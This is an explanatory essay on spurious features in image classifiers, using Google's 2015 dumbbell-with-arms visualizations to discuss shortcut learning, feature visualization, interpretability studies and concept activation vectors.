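# Whether an image classifier has learned the intended concept: the dumbbell with arms and the problem of spurious features

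## What it means for a classifier to learn a concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. People collect and label photographs, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the program's labels mostly match the human ones, without anyone writing down the rules it follows. Nearly all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the results on. The numbers that a picture produces inside the network are called its activations. The top layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network returns the class with the highest logit.

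The best-known training collection is ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, including "dumbbell". To grade a classifier, researchers set aside some photographs as a test set and count how many it labels correctly. The test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs, so they tend to have the same patterns. If most photographs of dumbbells show somebody lifting one, arms will be common in both sets. This could explain why, when researchers at Google had a network produce pictures of dumbbells in 2015, the dumbbells had arms attached.

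The last step of the computation makes the difficulty concrete. Write φ_j(x) for the j-th activation that picture x produces in the layer just below the logits. (ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that turns up throughout this literature, has 2,048 of them.) The logit for class k is then

f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

where training has set the weights w and the constant b. When an activation with a positive weight goes up, so does the score for the class. The formula has no separate column for things that belong to the object.

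The intended concept is the category that the people who labelled the pictures had in mind. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to appear with it without being part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". The distinction is not always clear. The paper lists the neighbouring keys as a spurious feature for "space bar", although people rarely see a space bar without them.

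*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which searched all of ImageNet for such cues, gives a stricter definition that takes the classifier into account. In its notation, C is the set of images that show the object and S is the set that show the cue. The cue is *correlated* with the class if it often appears with the object (C ∩ S) but also appears without it (S \ C), as arms do with dumbbells. It becomes a *spurious* feature when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and a *harmful* spurious feature when the cue alone, with no object in the picture, is enough to produce the label. Correlation depends only on the images, but whether a cue is a spurious feature also depends on the network, so two networks trained on the same images can have different spurious features.

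In their scheme, spurious features do harm in two ways. In a spurious class extension, the classifier gives the class label to images in C ∪ S instead of only to those in C. With a spurious shared feature, two classes share a cue, such as the jets of water that appear with both fireboats and fountains, and the classifier mislabels pictures of one class as the class that has more training pictures with that cue.

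### Four rules and one test set

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pictures. A hundred show a dumbbell, and 95 of those also show an arm. The other 900 have no dumbbell, but 9 of them show a bare gripping arm. Four classifiers each use a different rule for labeling a picture "dumbbell". The first applies the label if the picture shows a dumbbell, the second if it shows an arm, the third if it shows either, and the fourth only if it shows both.

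The "dumbbell" rule makes no errors. The "arm" rule misses the 5 dumbbells that nobody is holding and mislabels the 9 bare arms, for 14 errors. The "either" rule gets only the bare arms wrong, and the "both" rule gets only the unheld dumbbells wrong. We can now add two more sets, one with 100 pictures of dumbbells on a rack with nobody near and one with 100 pictures of arms with no dumbbell.

| Rule | Score on the test set | Racked dumbbells labelled "dumbbell" | Bare arms labelled "dumbbell" |
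|---|---|---|---|
| dumbbell | 100% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| arm | 98.6% | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| either | 99.1% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| both | 99.5% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

On the ordinary test, the four rules score within 1.4 points of each other, and the difference comes entirely from 14 pictures. If the photographers had happened not to take those 14, all four rules would score 100%. A real network also makes many unrelated mistakes, which would hide a gap this small. Each of the two extra sets completely separates some of the rules, but both sets are needed to tell all four apart, because "dumbbell" and "either" score the same on the racked dumbbells, and "dumbbell" and "both" score the same on the bare arms.

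A classifier that follows the "both" rule applies the label only when a dumbbell and an arm appear together. An arm alone never triggers the label, so by the definition above the arm is not a harmful spurious feature. The classifier still misses every dumbbell on a rack, because no arm is holding it. Someone who tests only for features that trigger the label by themselves will not find this fault.

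Trained networks do not follow exact rules like these, but adding up scores can produce all four patterns. Suppose the classifier assigns the label whenever its score reaches 5 points. If a dumbbell adds 6 points and an arm adds 2, the classifier follows the "dumbbell" rule on clear pictures, even though the arm also raises the score. If each adds 6, it follows "either", and if each adds 3, it follows "both". The assumption that contributions add up is plausible. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that for pictures of birds pasted onto landscapes, the logit for the whole picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the landscape alone.

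### Why training leaves the choice open

Training reduces the number of wrong labels a classifier gives to the training images, regardless of how it arrives at the correct ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which predictor it returns may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

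Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All scored very close to 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's standard accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Two copies also disagreed on about half the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, compared with a quarter of ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Pixelation is different from a spurious feature such as an arm, and none of these results show that any copy learned an unintended object. They do show that standard accuracy determines much less about a network's behavior than 50 nearly identical scores would suggest.

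D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the dumbbell problem from what they call a structural failure. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous, and a classifier trained on such photographs can learn to rely on the ink. The doctor may have known things the photograph does not show, so getting the best possible score on those photographs requires using the ink. In the dumbbell photographs, the object is in plain view and a classifier could score 100% by looking for the dumbbell alone. The network doesn't need the arm, but the photographs don't rule out a rule that includes it. More pictures of dumbbells on racks and of bare arms would help with this problem, but more pictures of inked lesions would not stop a classifier from relying on the ink.

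A classifier that hasn't learned the intended concept may have learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on the training pictures and on test pictures from the same source but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. A plain three-layer network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut. How easily a network learns a rule therefore depends partly on its architecture.

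A network may rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when another feature predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how dependably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on pictures containing one circle and one square, with the colour of each an imperfect sign of the class. When the two colours were equally dependable, the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, and this bias grew with the difference in size. With a fourfold difference, the bias persisted even when the larger shape's colour was the less dependable sign. In simpler tests on lists of numbers, linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth increased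 it. An arm often takes up more of a photograph than the dumbbell in its hand, so the same bias towards the arm is plausible.

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than its size. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that when texture determines an image's class, networks used a few coarse, low-frequency patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

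Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn "easier" into a quantity. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest message that conveys all the training labels. The message has two parts, a description of the rule and the corrections for what the rule predicts badly, so its expected length, leaving out a part that no rule can save, is

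L + N · D

where L is the length of the rule in bits, N the number of training pictures and D the average correction per picture. Take a short arm rule and a longer dumbbell rule with smaller corrections. The dumbbell rule wins once

N > (L_dumbbell − L_arm) / (D_arm − D_dumbbell).

Suppose the dumbbell rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the arm rule but saves 0.05 bits per picture. The arm rule then gives the shorter total description until the training set reaches 100,000 pictures. Real networks are not ideal compressors, but in experiments with coloured handwritten digits, the features they used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts.

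More data may not cure the problem. When N is larger still, the formula can favour a third, longer rule that uses both the object and the surroundings, because the surroundings do improve predictions on the training source. The formula then favours the object-only rule in a middle range of N but not above it.

### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A network may fail to recognize a dumbbell on a rack because none of its activations respond to dumbbells as such, or because some do but the last layer gives them too little weight. A network *encodes* a feature if one can read the feature off its activations. It *relies on* the feature if changing the feature changes the output.

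To find out whether a network represents a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object.

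Kirichenko and colleagues show that a network can learn features of the intended concept without relying on them to classify. They built pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and one of a harder pair in the bottom half: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, a car or a truck. The bottom half defined the label. When the top half agreed with the label in every training picture, the network relied on the top half and scored 0% on test pictures whose halves disagreed. The researchers then replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the existing activations for a balanced set of pictures. For the 7-or-9 and coat-or-dress versions, the new layer identified the bottom half with high accuracy.

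With perfect agreement, nothing in the training pictures marks the lower half as the intended one, so the 0% reflects the researchers' choice of that half as much as it reflects the network. Being able to tell coats from dresses by the network's activations also doesn't prove that the network learned about coats from its training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a control network on the top digits alone, and its activations still separated coats from dresses 92.1% of the time, about as well as those of the network trained on the full pictures. Training on the full pictures gave a clear gain only in the 7-or-9 version, 99% against 92%. The evidence of learning is firmer for training sets in which the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of pictures, where the networks' activations beat the control in every version, including cars and trucks.

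Their experiment with real photographs of birds had a similar result. One network had trained on birds whose background always matched their type. It got 38.4% right in its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. The network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it may have already had some knowledge of birds. A network can therefore do well when a cue is missing and still fail when the cue is contradictory.

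A network can also rely on information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and carry a list of activations for each, on a counting task. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of patches that showed objects with those from another picture changed the answer, even though probes could read little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from those patches, but the same swap no longer changed the answer. Hu and colleagues advise removing or altering the information and checking whether the output changes as expected.

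### When context is good evidence

An arm is still legitimate evidence of a dumbbell. In the invented test set, 10% of all pictures show a dumbbell, compared with 95 of the 104 pictures that show an arm, or 91%. If the object is blurred or half hidden, a classifier that ignored the arm would lose useful information. Even the best possible classifier relies to some degree on the weaker of two correlated features, so Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance beyond that as bias.

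People also use context to recognize objects. We usually see pots in kitchens and hydrants on streets, and this experience helps us recognize them there. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* recounts the criticism that early experiments on this effect did not account for response bias, since a person who had just seen a street might guess "hydrant" whatever object was shown. Later studies asked people to name what they saw, and the effect held up. For instance, *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* (Lauer, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) found that people recognized briefly shown objects better in fitting scenes than in unfitting ones.

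Scene context can have only a slight effect on people, though. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) briefly showed people an object in a scene and asked them to reproduce its exact state, such as how far open a laptop was. Compared with a neutral blend of scenes, an unfitting scene made the answers worse, but a fitting scene made them no better. The type of scene explained about 0.2% of the variation in errors. This figure does not apply directly to naming objects, which is a different task. But it is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' point that people respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, and are affected much less than networks when the context is missing.

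Relying on context is a fault when it overrides a clear view of the object, so that the classifier labels a bare arm as a dumbbell or misses a dumbbell on a rack. It also becomes a fault, though a less obvious one, when the classifier is used on pictures from a different source. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic adopts the classifier. One picture in ten still shows a dumbbell, with an arm as often as before, but half of the remaining pictures show a patient's bare gripping arm. An arm now raises the chance of a dumbbell from 10% to only 17%, but the network still gives it the weight that suited 91%. Whether relying on the arm is a fault therefore depends on where the pictures will come from. Someone sorting photographs of people exercising would hardly notice that the classifier was using an "arm" rule, but someone using the same rule to count dumbbells on warehouse shelves would get a count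 of zero.

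## Google's 2015 pictures of dumbbells with arms attached

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog dated 18 June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka asked how to check that a network has learned the right features. Their example was a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can have any size, colour or orientation. People who train a network on photographs of forks hope that it will pick up the handle and tines and ignore the rest. The three researchers suggested generating a picture that the network scores highly as a fork and looking at what the picture contains.

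For "dumbbell", the Google team showed four such pictures, and the dumbbells in them had arms attached. The team joked that no picture seemed complete "without a muscular weightlifter there to lift them". They concluded that the network had not fully captured the essence of a dumbbell, and guessed that it might never have seen one without an arm holding it. They added that visualization could help correct this kind of training mishap.

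The dumbbell passage is under a hundred words long, and most of the post is about the dreamlike pictures that result from amplifying whatever a layer detects in a photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the dumbbell network only as one they had designed. Their title is a reference to Google's Inception architecture, but they don't identify the particular network or training set behind the dumbbell pictures. They don't give the number of training photographs with and without arms, or say how many pictures they generated before choosing four. They also don't report testing how the network labeled a dumbbell on the floor or a bare arm.

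Different networks can pick up different cues for the same class, so it matters which network produced Google's pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) tested candidate cues drawn from GPT-4's suggestions and reports that, in five newer models that answer questions about pictures, the cues with the largest effect for "dumbbell" were kettlebells, yoga blocks, fitness trackers and floor tiles.

### Were there no dumbbells without arms?

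If the network trained on ImageNet, somebody could check the guess by counting arms in the dumbbell photographs. There seems to be no published count of arms, but there is one of faces. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues ran a face detector over 1,431,093 images and paid crowdworkers to correct the results. They found at least one face in 17% of the images. The share ranged from 0.1% for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish, to 97.5% for "bridegroom", and exceeded half in 106 of the 1,000 classes. An earlier audit, *Large image datasets* (2020), relied on automatic detection and found people in only 83,436 images, about a third of the number in which the 2021 study found faces.

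Both teams released their data, so anyone can look up the share of dumbbell photographs that show a face. That share would be a poor substitute for a count of arms, though, because a close-up of a hand gripping a dumbbell shows an arm but no face.

Yang and colleagues also removed the cue and measured the effect, a test that the dumbbell case lacked. They blurred the faces in the test photographs and ran 24 networks on them that had been trained on unblurred photographs. The share of photographs with the correct label among a network's top five guesses fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Since most ImageNet photographs contain no face, this average is a poor measure of the effect on classes whose photographs are full of people. When the researchers blurred the training photographs as well, the score for "harmonica" fell by 8.9 points, but the face often overlaps the harmonica,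 so blurring it can also obscure the object.

The guess is also stronger than it needs to be. A network can learn to use the arm even if a few of its training photographs show dumbbells on racks, because getting those few wrong adds little to the total error.

### How to get a picture out of a classifier

Researchers call the technique feature visualization, or activation maximization. It dates from 2009, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to an ImageNet classifier two years before the dumbbells appeared. They looked for the picture

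I* = arg max_I [ S_c(I) − λ‖I‖² ]

where I is a picture written as a long list of pixel values, S_c(I) is the logit of class c, and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues measured pixel values from the average training picture, so the penalty grows as the picture moves away from that average.

The search proceeds in small steps. Start from some picture, such as random noise, and run it through the network. Then compute the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, allow for the pull of the penalty, and repeat:

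I ← I + η(∇S_c(I) − 2λI)

Here η is the step size. The gradient comes from backpropagation, as in training, but it is used to change the picture while the weights stay fixed. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise, while Simonyan and colleagues started from a picture of all zeros and added the average training picture back at the end. Either way, the search usually settles on a picture that no small change would improve, though a quite different picture might score higher.

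It may seem odd to maximize the logit when the classifier also gives a probability, which is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

with the sum running over all classes. Suppose there are three classes and each has a score of 5, so each has a probability of one third. Raising the dumbbell score to 7 lifts its probability to 79%. Lowering the other two scores to 3 does exactly the same, with no more of a dumbbell in the picture than before. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit to keep the search on the class in question, and when they tried the probability, the results were less distinct. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from logits. They mention another possible reason, which is that the probability may simply be harder to optimize.

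Using the logit has a drawback for the dumbbell question. The classifier returns the class with the highest logit, so an arm that adds two points to both "dumbbell" and "barbell" does not help decide between them, but it would still appear in the picture.

Without a penalty or other constraint, the search ends in noise and meaningless fine patterns that nevertheless get a very high score. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. They trace part of the problem to layers that skip or pool positions in the picture, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Mordvintsev and colleagues had the same difficulty turning noise into a banana until they required the picture to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels.

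Later methods differ mostly in this constraint. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture after each step. Others shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and two random shifts, the larger of up to 16 pixels. Another option is to train a second model on photographs, then search only among pictures it can produce or favour pictures it rates as realistic.

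### What an arm in the picture can mean

An arm in a generated picture is better evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score than an arm in a training photograph. If a photograph of a man lifting a dumbbell gets a high score, the arm may have contributed nothing and be there only because dumbbells are usually photographed with arms. The search changes pixels to raise the logit, so it should produce an arm only if arm-like pixels do so. Olah and colleagues defend the technique on the ground that optimization separates the things that cause a network's response from the things that merely accompany the causes. So if the constraint on the picture didn't itself favour arms, the dumbbell pictures support the modest conclusion that arms added to the score in that network.

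At least three kinds of classifier fit this conclusion, corresponding to the "both", "either" and "dumbbell" rules from the invented test set. The first labels an image "dumbbell" only if an arm is present too, the second applies the label even to an arm alone, and the third uses the arm only as extra evidence for a dumbbell, which may not be a fault.

A small calculation shows why the picture doesn't separate them. Let d and a, each between 0 and 1, stand for how clearly a picture shows a dumbbell and an arm. Suppose the score is w_d·d + w_a·a and 5 points are again enough for the label. With a penalty of the same form as Simonyan's and λ = 0.5, the search maximizes

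w_d·d + w_a·a − 0.5(d² + a²)

Adding more arm improves this total as long as w_a is greater than a, and the same is true of the dumbbell. If both weights are above 1, the search therefore raises both amounts to their limit.

| Classifier | Points for a dumbbell | Points for an arm | Picture that the search finds | Dumbbell on a rack | Bare arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs the arm | 3 | 3 | dumbbell with arm | missed | no label |
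| accepts the arm alone | 6 | 6 | dumbbell with arm | labelled | labelled |
| counts the arm as extra | 6 | 2 | dumbbell with arm | labelled | no label |

All three searches end in the same picture, though it does rule out some other classifiers. If the arm had no weight, the penalty would remove it from the picture, and if the dumbbell had no weight, the picture would show only an arm. Real networks don't simply add up two features, but in a more complicated network there is more that a picture can fail to show, so I see no reason to expect the picture to be easier to interpret.

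The remedy depends on which error the network makes. If it recognizes dumbbells only when an arm is present, more photographs of dumbbells on racks would help. A network that labels an arm alone as a dumbbell needs photographs of bare arms under other labels. The guess that the network had never seen an unheld dumbbell suggests the first error, but the pictures are equally consistent with the second.

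*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already described a more direct test, which is to cover parts of a photograph and see how the classifier's output changes. In the toy example, covering the arm removes the label only for the first classifier, while covering the dumbbell removes it for the first and third, so the two tests together identify all three. The test is harder to interpret with real photographs, because the hand hides the handle and a patch over the hand also covers part of the dumbbell. Photographs of dumbbells on a rack and photographs of bare arms avoid this problem. In 2018, other researchers tested the arm as a concept inside a network.

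### One class, many appearances

Members of the same class can look very different, and it is hard to show them all in a single picture. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that each of their pictures combined different aspects of a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) treated this as a defect in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. "Grocery store", for instance, covers both storefronts and rows of produce, and a search that starts from noise may mix the two or settle on one. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that searches from different random starts usually produce the same picture. Four dumbbell pictures with arms may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

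To address this, they chose the starting points deliberately. For each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class, they recorded the 4,096 activations in a late layer of the network. They compressed these activations to two dimensions and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a search from each average.

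This produced different pictures for the same class. "Bow tie" gave a tie on a white background, ties on one or two people, and ties on cats. The closest parallel to the dumbbell is "fishing reel", which gave reels by themselves, reels next to fish, and people fishing at sea. Viewers who saw only the people fishing might have concluded that the network couldn't recognize a reel without a fisherman. The dumbbell network may likewise have learned an armless version of the dumbbell that the four pictures didn't show.

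One weakness of the method is that the starting photographs influence the resulting pictures. Some of the surroundings in a picture may be left over from the average, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by hand. But the starting point doesn't fully determine the result. When the researchers started a "fishing reel" search from a photograph of a fish on grass, the search added more fish instead of a reel. The network seems to count fish as evidence for reels, though nobody tested it on photographs of fish alone.

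They also found that a picture generated for a class may not be one that the network would label with that class. Some of the pictures they generated for "grocery store" scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Likewise, an arm can raise a picture's dumbbell score while another class still scores higher.

Olah and colleagues used a simpler way to get variety, generating several pictures at once and adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. One unit in their network at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because its picture showed eyes and downward curves. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a furry-looking texture.

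The same procedure might produce a dumbbell without an arm. If that picture also scored high enough to get the label, it would be strong evidence that the network doesn't need the arm, but it wouldn't show whether a bare arm is enough. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that pushing the pictures to differ can add unrelated details, so an arm that appears in only one of several pictures would be weak evidence.

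### Can people predict a network from its pictures?

If these pictures explain what a network responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using Inception V1, a Google network also known as GoogLeNet. Ten people looked at reference pictures for one unit inside the network and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were generated pictures and 92% of the time when they were photographs that strongly activated the unit. Guessing would give 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs.

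The generated pictures helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy with a single reference picture was 65% for generated pictures and 73% for photographs. Borowski and colleagues had made the task as easy as they could by choosing the new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations. People can also get the answer right by matching one scene to another. Somebody who sees arms and dumbbells in the reference pictures will pick the photograph that has both, and will be right without knowing which of the two the unit responds to.

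Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that avoids this problem. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and one with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. This is very close to asking whether covering the arm or covering the dumbbell would reduce the activation more.

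The team recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one kind of reference picture. Accuracy was as follows:

| Reference pictures | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| generated pictures | 67% |
| photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

Participants did better with the generated pictures than with no reference pictures, but not significantly better than with the alternatives. The two lead authors, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. A simple rule that needs no reference pictures, choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered, scored 63%.

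These results don't apply directly to the dumbbell pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues studied units in the middle of the network, whose meaning nobody knows in advance, and a picture for a named class may be easier to interpret. Their patches also had a fixed size and shape, which may not fit the part of the photograph that matters. Still, they tested whether people can infer from what appears in a picture what would happen if it were gone, which is the inference people are tempted to draw from the dumbbell pictures. People did this only a little better with a picture than without one.

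### The top of the score and the rest of it

The visualizations themselves can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show almost anything, while barely changing how it handles photographs. Nobody suspects Google of doing this, so the paper's work on an unaltered Inception V1 is more relevant here.

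They reasoned that if a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity between the two patterns of activation in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the network, the generated pictures scored close to 0, which means that the activations for generated cats were about as different from those for photographs of cats as the activations for photographs of airplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

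Generated pictures have strange colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is expected. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they point out that the mismatch extends to middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes photographs. The later rise in similarity still allows a weaker claim, because the logit depends directly only on the last activations, which are more alike for the two kinds of picture than earlier ones. But similar final activations can arise in different ways, so an arm might raise a generated picture's score through computations that arms in photographs seldom trigger.

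They also proved that no improvement in the search can remove the problem entirely. Let f be the response of a unit to every possible picture. A perfect visualization would give the pictures where f is highest and lowest, along with the two values, f_max and f_min. Someone then uses this information to predict f everywhere, by any method at all; call the prediction D. For every network there is another one, f′, with exactly the same visualization, for which

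max_x |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

For some picture, the prediction is wrong by at least half the full range. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values would do no worse. The result holds even if we know that f is a neural network that fits its training data as well as possible. A guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

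This is a worst-case statement. It doesn't show that two networks Google might plausibly have trained would share a picture and differ so widely, and the picture x where the prediction fails could be one that no camera would ever take. But the three toy classifiers share a picture and still classify racked dumbbells and bare arms differently, and both are ordinary things to photograph.

A simpler problem with looking only at the maximum, raised by Borowski and colleagues, is that a feature producing, say, 70% of the highest activation may never appear in a visualization. In the toy example, the classifier that counts the arm as extra gives 8 points to a dumbbell with an arm and 6 to a dumbbell without one. The second gets 75% of the maximum, easily enough to be labeled a dumbbell, but it may not appear in the visualization because the search favors higher scores. Olah and colleagues concede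 that photographs have an advantage here, because they can be chosen from the whole range of activations. They also write that visualization alone will never give a fully satisfactory understanding of a network.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider such pictures useful for exploring, though not for confirming a hypothesis, and they recommend viewing them next to real photographs. The dumbbell pictures worked well for exploring because they drew attention to the arms, which an accuracy score would not have done.

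### Better pictures

Much of the research after 2015 tried to make the pictures clearer. *Inceptionism* appeared in the same month as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), which combined several new constraints to make the pictures more recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues obtained more natural colours by starting from averaged photographs, and reduced the number of repeated fragments by updating the middle of the picture more often than the edges. The most realistic pictures come from methods that use a second model trained on photographs.

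A more realistic picture can be worse evidence of whether the classifier treats the arm as part of a dumbbell. Olah and colleagues point out that when a second model helps to draw the picture, it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from that model. A second model trained on photographs taken in gyms might add an arm to every dumbbell, even if the classifier gives arms no weight. Weaker constraints reduce this risk but produce stranger pictures.

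By this standard, the crude look of the 2015 pictures counts in their favour. A requirement that neighbouring pixels be correlated contains no information about arms, so any arms in the resulting pictures must come from the classifier. But this may not have been the only constraint. Olah and colleagues report that the 2015 work also explored a richer statistical model of images for class pictures, and the post doesn't specify which version produced the dumbbells.

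A picture is more informative when it shows the cue without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues generated pictures for separate components of a class's score, using an adversarially robust network, which is trained to give the same answer despite small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. If a picture showed mainly the cue and still got the class label with high confidence, they took this as a strong sign that the cue alone was enough, then checked it on real photographs. Google's pictures showed both the dumbbell and the arm, so they could not indicate whether the arm alone was enough.

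## Testing the arm as a concept inside the network

In 2017 a team at Google Brain re-examined the dumbbell using Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept that a person has chosen, such as "arms", raises a network's score for a class. The team described a first version in *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) and published the method as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet has no class for arms, so they collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. "Arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. They presented this as quantitative confirmation of the arms seen in Google's 2015 pictures.

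The chart with this result covers every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3, a later Google network. The dumbbell scores and the names of the other concepts appear only in that chart. The result is more impressive if those concepts are closely related to dumbbells, since "arms" would outscore an unrelated object more easily than it would outscore "hands" or "gym".

### From pictures of arms to a score

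The method starts with two sets of pictures, one showing the concept, here arms, and one chosen at random. The researcher runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The concept vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the side with the arm pictures.

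The second step uses photographs of the class, here dumbbells. Write f(x) for the activations of photograph x at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the dumbbell logit. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

gives the rate at which the logit changes when the activations of x move slightly in the arm direction. The TCAV score is the share of dumbbell photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

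Suppose the layer has only two activations and the arm vector is (0.6, 0.8). Five dumbbell photographs might give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient of the dumbbell logit | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the score is 0.8. Photograph 5 counts as much as photograph 1, although its effect is a tenth as large.

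In the first version, Kim and colleagues added the whole vector to the activations and counted the photographs whose class probability went up. They admitted that this was "a bit ad-hoc", because the result, unlike the sign of a derivative, can depend on the length of the vector.

The score depends heavily on the choice of layer. The dumbbell logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just below it, so its gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every photograph. S(x) is therefore also the same for every photograph, and any single vector scores 1 if S(x) is positive, however small, and 0 if it is negative.

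### The comparison with random vectors

A layer with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 activations at each position has 100,352 activations. With so many dimensions and only 60 pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets, even if the "concept" is 30 unrelated pictures. The method will therefore produce a vector for a meaningless concept, and that vector may get a high score by chance.

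To guard against this, the researcher fits the arm vector many times, each time against a different random set, and computes a score from each fit. Fitting one random set against another gives a second group of scores for comparison. Kim's slides for *Interpretability beyond feature attribution* describe the last step as a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two groups.

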